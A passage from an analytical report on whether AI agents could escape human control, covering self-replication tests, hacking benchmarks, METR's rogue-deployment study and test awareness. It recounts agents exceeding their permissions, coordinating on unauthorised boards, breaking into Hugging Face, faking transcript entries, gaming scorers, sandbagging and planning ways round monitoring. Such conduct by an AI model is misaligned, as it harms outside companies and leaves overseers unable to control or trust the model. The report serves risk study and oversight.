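| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

Even the oldest of these models broke into the server every time. It failed at the more tedious work of transferring a huge set of files and making them run, which later models did better. Excluding runs in which the model refused to take part, the success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and its rate falls to 15% if those count as failures.

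Some of the Qwen models could copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of its runs, and it needs only one data-centre chip, which rents for one or two dollars an hour. In another experiment, Air and colleagues prompted it once on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy copied itself to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland copied itself to a server in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the prompt.

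Would copies like these multiply in the wild? Suppose each attempt takes *t* hours and succeeds with probability *p*, and a copy runs for *T* hours before somebody removes it. On average it then produces

*R* = *pT*/*t*

new copies. If *R* is above one, the number of copies grows, and if it is below one they die out. Air and colleagues put the time for each replication at 30 to 60 minutes. With attempts that take an hour and succeed 33% of the time, defenders would have to remove the average copy within three hours. At 6%, which is what a larger Qwen model managed on the third server in a chain, they would have about 17 hours. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of ten days for how long the median organisation takes to detect an intruder.

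That comparison overstates today's danger. The formula assumes another suitable server is always within reach, and the success rates come from servers with no firewall or intrusion detection. The researchers also told the agent where its target was. Few servers on the open internet have the right chips, and Air and colleagues think finding ones with a usable flaw would be the main obstacle. The true value of *p* is therefore probably far lower than 33%.

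To escape, a leading model first has to get hold of its own weights. Anthropic and OpenAI each required two people to approve access to weights in May 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Open-weight models don't face this barrier because anyone can download them. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, but warned that this didn't show whether they would match the latest jumps in capability.

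These agents tried to replicate because Air and colleagues told them to, not on their own initiative. The paper cites AISI as having seen no spontaneous attempts, even as scores on AISI's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

### Breaking into networks

The most demanding public test of hacking so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built. Security specialists reviewed the design, and nobody deliberately planted a vulnerability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke through the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, never did. As recently as April, AISI had announced the first model to get through a much smaller, weakly defended network.

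Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

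The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from hacking. That matters a lot for the public versions but less for agents inside an AI company, since OpenAI had switched off the same kind of safeguard for GPT-5.6 Sol in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A setup error also gave the models some access at the start that they should not have had, so the result is weaker evidence that they could get in from outside.

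The third condition, that no security team was watching, matters most here because nobody could notice the intrusion, lock an account or disconnect a machine. AISI said that its earlier simulated networks also did not penalise an agent for setting off alerts. An agent that is very good at finding a route through such a network may therefore not be able to stay in a defended one.

Success on real software was less complete. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

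Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. An agent with that ability could probably take the kind of power that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to withhold from AI.

### Working together: the attack on Hugging Face

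The largest known case of agents cooperating without permission led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it.

OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May 2026. In late June, agents gained administrator access to an internal system and left each other messages there. On 4 July they used it so heavily that it stopped working, which prompted a security investigation. OpenAI paused some of its tests and moved to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within a day new agents had started exchanging messages.

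These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the specified weakness does not lead to the flag. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found signs of other agents. Late on 8 July, one of them set up a new message board. An agent that discovered the board wrote, "We've found other agents!" By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

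The agents were trying to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to go through the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified weakness, so they spent days trying to fool that check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

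The agents organised this effort surprisingly well. The one that had started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then gave hundreds of assignments to others. "Recruiters" looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but produce useful information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached even with much more time. But some agents impersonated others, and the group eventually devised a way to sign messages.

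The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for clues about the scorer. On the morning of 11 July, agents found a way to read data from the company's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own programs there. About 700 agents joined in. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. By the next morning they had accessed several private database records and code repositories, but had found nothing useful about the scorer.

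The attack collapsed at about 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including those coordinating it, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended those runs, but they don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which the investigation did not cover, continued after that date.

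The investigation had other gaps. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not question the research model. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries that agents had made while testing ways to disguise their actions. The false entries the investigators found were all small and obvious, but subtler ones would be harder to find.

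OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

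A smaller incident two weeks later suggests that other companies' models may also cooperate in this way. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The agent also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI is not certain that the agent knew it was dealing with real people.

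### Rival readings of the incident

The UN's scientific panel saw the Hugging Face incident as an early warning and said that stopping these agents proves little about whether people could stop stronger ones. Later results support the panel. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but five months after the incident two newer models did so in every completed run. OpenAI has confirmed that Astra had no part in the attack.

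Techdirt, a technology news site, objected that the agents were not "rogue", and the objection has some merit. OpenAI started the agents, told them to hack something, and rewarded them for a score, which they pursued until the end. Nobody found them trying to survive or to free themselves. As far as the investigators could tell, even the disguised transcripts were meant for an automatic scorer, not for people. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. These agents arguably don't qualify, because OpenAI knew it was running them.

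Even if the agents weren't rogue, they disobeyed. Their instructions limited them to the specified weakness, and their own reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of bounds. The label "rogue" hardly matters to whether AI can escape control, because an agent that wants a better score needs the same skills to break into a company as one that wants its freedom.

Others blame weak security. Yann LeCun has called the sandboxes badly designed, and Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the break-in. The best evidence for this view comes from early July, when OpenAI knew that agents had been misusing an internal system, restarted its tests after a partial repair, and had the same problem again the next day. AISI drew a similar lesson about itself, since it had no monitoring designed to watch its test in real time.

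But blaming weak security is less reassuring than it was in July. Hugging Face is a separate company with its own defences, and the agents got through those too. Zero Energy had fairly strong defences and no planted flaw. If better agents can beat better security, most of the world's networks will come to count as weak. Neither case properly tested security with alert people behind it.

On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, the incident was a deviation. The known damage, which was some private records and code plus the cost of cleaning up, is far below their $1.4 billion threshold, and the incident ended because people's systems stopped it, not because the agents chose to stop. It fits the category awkwardly, though, because a deviation is supposed to be easy to stop. The agents were inside Hugging Face's servers for about two days, and OpenAI's first attempt to end the message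 boards failed. If the same agents had targeted something whose loss shuts down hospitals or ports, two days would have been enough for bounded loss of control. The incident was not close to strict loss of control, since the agents never moved to computers where people could not reach them.

### Surviving a determined response

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is the most thorough study of whether agents could keep operating outside human control. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they monitored their agents. METR then asked whether those agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

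The motive METR had in mind was mundane, since developers reward agents for finishing tasks and extra computing power helps to finish them. On one hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts. Broad permissions and gaps in monitoring gave agents the opportunity. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one highly robust. In June, METR added that agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation or withstood a high-priority effort to shut it down.

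The same models could do almost all of METR's programming tasks, so they did not lack technical skill. Spreading and staying hidden for weeks is harder, according to 80,000 Hours, because an agent has to do a long series of things without one serious mistake. It has to know who is watching, keep its access working, set up replacements and communicate with them quietly. If somebody becomes suspicious, all the records it has left must fit an innocent story. Agents do most of their best work by trial and error, but they can't rely on it here because they may not get another chance after the first failure.

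In METR's tests, agents made mistakes that a competent person would have avoided, such as disguising a command in a way that made it more conspicuous. They also judged strategies poorly. Rein wrote 16 plans for getting round Anthropic's monitoring that would work and 16 that would not, and the best Anthropic models did barely better than chance at telling them apart. He estimated that a misbehaving agent at Anthropic could get away with any single action fairly easily, but would have to take so many that the company would catch it within days, or weeks at most.

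METR acknowledged that any company could have dropped out of the exercise without the public knowing, and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims it thought were not solid or relevant enough. It also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Agents can now do much longer tasks on their own than they could in March, so the verdict may already be out of date.

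The Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence on whether agents can do what escaping control would take. Cooperation made up for some of what METR found missing, since an agent could hand its work to a successor before its budget ran out. But a thousand agents also leave more traces, and in early July the volume of their activity gave them away. Despite their organisation, hundreds of agents also shared a false belief about how OpenAI would score them, which is the kind of bad judgement METR described.

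The agents showed little sign of resistance when their access ended. For example, Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided the service must be overloaded and waited for it to recover, and another that left a note on the board that its login no longer worked. The coordinators had gone by then, so this may understate what the group could have done at its height. The agents also had no particular reason to fight for survival, since they were only trying to pass a test.

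AISI's incident was similar. Staff ended every run within an hour of the first alarm, but the agents had been misbehaving for three days before that. This evidence suggests that agents are much better at going unnoticed for a while, often because nobody is looking closely, than at avoiding shutdown once somebody is.

### How to find out whether agents could last

A direct test would add the defenders that Zero Energy left out. Researchers could build a large closed network, give agents a foothold in it, tell them to stay, and hire a professional security team to protect it. At a time unknown to the agents, the researchers would tell the team that the network had an intruder. They would record how long the team took to remove the last copy of the agents, and whether the team was right when it declared the network clean. Human hackers should attempt the same task for comparison.

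If the agents usually lasted for weeks against a team hunting for them, METR's verdict would no longer hold. If they were gone within a day even when they could hack as well as GPT-6.2 Astra, that would be strong evidence that breaking in and staying in are different abilities, and that agents still lack the second. Like the real internet, the test network should contain only a few machines with suitable chips. Otherwise the agents would have far more places to hide than they would outside it.

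Rein's 32 plans offer a much quicker early indicator, because each new model can sort them in minutes. A model that sorted them as well as security experts might not be able to carry out the good plans, but one that still did no better than chance would be unlikely to come up with them.

Real incidents will also provide evidence if companies publish enough about them. The useful figures are how long agents acted without permission before anyone noticed, and how long they continued afterwards. It would be a bad sign if agents began to continue for longer after being noticed, or if investigators found that agents had prepared replacements before anyone tried to shut them down.

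## What the limits of today's systems can show about later ones

In early 2026, AI agents probably could not have survived a determined effort to remove them. Anyone who infers from this that loss of control is implausible also needs a reason to think later agents will fail. The strength of that reason depends on what causes the limit.

### Limits of a design and stages on a trend

Some limits follow from a system's design. Language models, for example, are far too slow to balance a legged robot, however well they reason.

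Other limits shrink as models improve. In less than a year, Claude models went from rarely getting a copy of a language model running on another server to usually succeeding. The older and newer models are all language models that act through tools, so that basic design did not cause the earlier failures.

These limits look the same at any one time, because the system fails whatever the cause. One way to tell them apart is to watch newer systems of the same design. If the design is at fault, those systems should keep failing at the same tasks even as they improve at others. Yann LeCun's claim that language models cannot plan complex actions in the physical world implies this pattern, so each new language model tests the claim. GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robot arms far better than GPT-5.5 did, which is some evidence against it, although the tasks were short.

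Another way is to give the same system more time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let the models read and write far more tokens (words or parts of words) per task than testers usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens increased the average success rate by about 12 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, nearly doubling the usual maximum added only 0.3 points.

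If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, its low score at a smaller budget was partly due to the test's budget limit. On FrontierMath, most of the later models were still improving at the largest budget, while the two oldest levelled off sooner. The gain is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems. But the models' failures on FrontierMath were clearly part of an improving trend. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 98% on the hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

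A flat curve is harder to interpret. In a long simulated cyberattack, the oldest model stopped improving because it had apparently reached the limit of its ability. The newest stopped improving because it had already completed most of the steps. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve can also flatten because the test handles a model's memory badly or caps its number of turns. A real limit in one model also may not apply to the next one.

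A limit that comes from a system's design applies only to systems with that design. LeCun himself expects a different kind of AI to succeed where language models fail. Uuk and colleagues add that findings about text-based systems may not apply to other systems. For example, a language model deceives people by writing something false, but a different kind of planning system might deceive them by withholding data.

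AI companies are also trying to remove many of these limits. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objected that some of the missing abilities make AI products more useful, so the company would be working to add them. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what evidence would show that it no longer held.

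### When something else can do the job

A limit can also last but stop mattering. Suppose that escaping control takes four abilities: hacking, self-copying, avoiding detection and physical work. A future system has a 90% chance of having each of the first three and a 10% chance of being able to do the physical work. If these chances are independent, the chance that it has all four abilities is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 7%.

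Now add an independent 50% chance that people would do the physical work for it. The work goes undone only if the system can neither do it nor get help, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. The work therefore gets done with a chance of 55%, and the chance that the system has everything it needs is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.55 ≈ 40%.

The system is no better at physical work than before. The numbers are invented, so neither result is an estimate of the real risk. They only illustrate how much such a calculation depends on its weakest part, and on whether anything can replace that part.

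The abilities are probably not independent. A system that is good at deceiving monitors may also be good at recruiting people, which would make success more likely. But a security team that notices the hacking might also find the helpers. Depending on how the chances are related, the first result could be from zero to 10%, and the second from 20% to 60%. These ranges do not overlap, so in this example human help makes escape more likely however the chances are related.

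According to the review of DeepMind's safety case, stealth may be less necessary for causing severe harm than it seemed. DeepMind had assumed that an AI system would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The reviewers pointed to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth, because the software already had access to important systems and the usual checks failed.

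These examples are better evidence about brief disasters than about lasting ones. Both were accidents that people noticed quickly, and Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a threshold for severe harm. An agent trying to stay out of control for months would still need stealth. But the examples show that basing a safety argument on one missing ability is risky. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a later safety case that relied mainly on controls and other safeguards. It notes that many of the objections to this case would have defeated an argument from inability alone. One was that an AI system might use strategies no human would, so comparing its skills with people's could understate the risk.

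### What "weakly plausible" means

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence in 19 studies of AI systems. They looked at eight properties that writers on loss of control consider important: agency, self-copying, persuasion, self-preservation, situational awareness, strategic deception, reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted) and goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the training but not later situations).

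Three of the researchers rated each study on construct validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure), content validity (whether it covers the whole property), and external validity (whether its results would hold outside the experiment). For example, a study showing that a model can write a persuasive message to a volunteer would have low external validity if the volunteer had nothing to lose by agreeing.

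Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that the evidence points towards a risk but has serious weaknesses. The grade is not a probability, so a very likely danger could still receive it if nobody had studied that danger well. They also declined to combine the eight properties into one figure, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties work together.

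Six of the properties got the same grade. Self-copying was "speculative", because the two studies of it disagreed. Situational awareness was "weakly implausible", largely because models had failed a well-designed set of tests by Google DeepMind. The grades depend a good deal on judgement. All three raters agreed on only 60% of the scores, and the researchers estimated that stricter raters would have called most of the properties speculative. The researchers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results over negative ones.

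The models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Models have since become much better at copying themselves. Newer models are also better at recognising when they are being tested, which is one part of situational awareness.

More research may not fix the lack of realistic tests. None of the studies scored high for external validity, and Uuk and colleagues think that responsible researchers may never be able to get a high score for the most dangerous abilities. To find out whether an agent could survive on the open internet, researchers would have to release one and try to remove it, and if it survived, the experiment would itself have caused a loss of control. Even AISI's hacking test in the summer of 2026, which was not designed to test survival, led to unauthorised actions on the live internet.

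The absence of a realistic demonstration is therefore weak evidence that AI systems lack these abilities, but it isn't evidence that they have them. Someone who explained away every missing demonstration this way could never discover that they were wrong.

### Why tests understate ability

Tests can understate what a model can do when testers fail to bring out its full ability (poor elicitation), for example by giving it too little time or tools that do not work well. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites research in which mistakes in tool use accounted for half or more of the failures in many tests of agents. Some of those mistakes are the agent's own, but better software around the same model would eliminate others.

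Readers can also mistake an old model's failure for a limit of current AI, since the model may already have been out of date when it was tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models. The median paper used models about 10 points behind the best available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The true gap may be smaller, because most papers did not give the date of their tests and the researchers had to estimate it. Among the papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.5 points.

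A model may also do worse on purpose if it recognises a test. Models often recognise tests. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it thought they were testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones. But the researchers had asked the models to look for tests, and a model in the middle of a task might not do so.

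Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, is rarer. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. These experiments gave the models an obvious reason to underperform. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on several hard tests suggest that leading models do not usually hide their abilities, though they could still do so selectively.

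### Why tests overstate it

An artificial setting can make a task much easier than it is in reality. The agents that copied models between servers, for instance, knew where to find a computer with a flaw and suitable chips. Artificial settings can also produce behaviour that might not otherwise occur. Uuk and colleagues criticise a well-known set of experiments on resistance to shutdown because harmful action was the only way for the models to preserve their goals. Such results show that models can behave badly under pressure, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

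Benchmarks can also overstate ability because they differ from real work. Many use multiple-choice questions, which models can sometimes answer with shortcuts. Recognising a test can also raise a score as well as lower it. Some agents that were supposed to do research on the web came across the test's own data, noted that it was a benchmark for AI systems, and copied the answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 got around another web-research test by using the reasoning it was meant to measure.

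Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. The objection that test scores can overstate ability in real work applies less to mathematics, because proving an open problem is real mathematical work.

An agent's success at a task is stronger evidence about its ability than a failure is. If the agent succeeds without cheating, it has the ability under at least those conditions. If it fails, the cause could be a lack of ability, a short time limit, a broken tool or a decision not to try. The argument from present limits relies on failures, so it requires more careful tests than a claim that an agent can do something.

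### Forecasts that failed in both directions

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could manage without people, and each has made a forecast that went wrong. In January 2026, Cotra forecast what agents' time horizons would be at the end of the year. She works at METR and follows this progress closely, but by March she thought her forecast was much too low. She had allowed some chance of faster progress, so the result was not a complete surprise.

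Lee made the opposite mistake, expecting Starship's delivery robots to be everywhere soon. The robots did their job well but spread much more slowly than he expected.

Cotra's forecast was about the best result that any agent could achieve, while Lee's was about the number of machines in use. A company that has one such agent can run thousands of copies, but somebody has to build, sell and repair each machine. Software has improved quickly and robots have spread slowly, but it would be a mistake to predict the future pace of either from the past pace of the other. Two examples are too few to establish a rule, though, and people remember failed forecasts better than ones that came true.

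Researchers could build a better record by asking forecasters, before each major model comes out, what it will be able to do. They could separately ask how many robots will be doing paid work a year later. If the forecasts about models kept being too low, people should expect present limits in software to be overcome sooner than specialists predict.

### Whether there will be warning

Some people accept that AI's limits will be overcome but expect plenty of warning. Escaping control takes several abilities, so there will probably be a period when agents have some but not all of them. AI companies run so many agents that the first to try escaping would probably be barely capable of it and make obvious mistakes. The Hugging Face break-in fits this expectation because the agents got through a company's defences long before they could have survived a serious attempt to remove them. Progress in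 overcoming physical limits should be even easier to see, because nobody could build a hundred million robots in secret.

But when a task requires several abilities at once, steady progress in each can produce a sudden change in the result. If the chance of having each of four independent abilities rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of having all four rises from 6% to 66%. Something similar may have happened with Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, where OpenAI's models went from no success to complete success within months. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which measures how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, calling the model "a meaningful step change." The announcement is promotional, but the foundation runs its own tests.

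How sudden a change looks depends partly on what people measure. A test that counts only complete success will show no progress until a model can almost complete the whole task. The simulated attack that McFadyen and colleagues used has 32 steps, so counting completed steps can reveal progress much earlier. Tests of evasion and long-term survival could also use partial scores.

More worryingly, tests may stop giving warnings because models recognise them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something outside its authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The drop could be a real improvement, but Forkast reported that Apollo Research had found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the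 model reasoned at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of failures in tests does not prove that a model will be reliable elsewhere.

It is unclear how much models' awareness of being tested changes what they do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' behaviour changed little when they remarked that they were in a test. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), one model took unsafe actions in 24% of cases when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not, but the researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one case, a model suspected that the correct response was to refuse an instruction to pour something, but poured it anyway.

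Warnings also help only if people have time to act on them. Uuk and colleagues argue that safety research is unlikely to keep pace with research on AI's abilities without a deliberate effort, because the latter gets vastly more money and moves faster. They are replying to the argument that there must be time for safety research to catch up, since nothing catastrophic has happened yet. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt rules that do not work, but if they wait for clear evidence, they may leave people unprotected.

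Some limits will probably give more warning than others before they are overcome. A rapid rise in the number of capable robots would be a visible sign that AI might soon be able to outlive humanity. It would be much less useful as a warning of a lasting takeover that relied on human workers, since that could happen before the robots existed. Such a takeover would depend first on hacking, evasion and persuasion, and the Zero Energy results suggest that hacking, at least, can improve within months.
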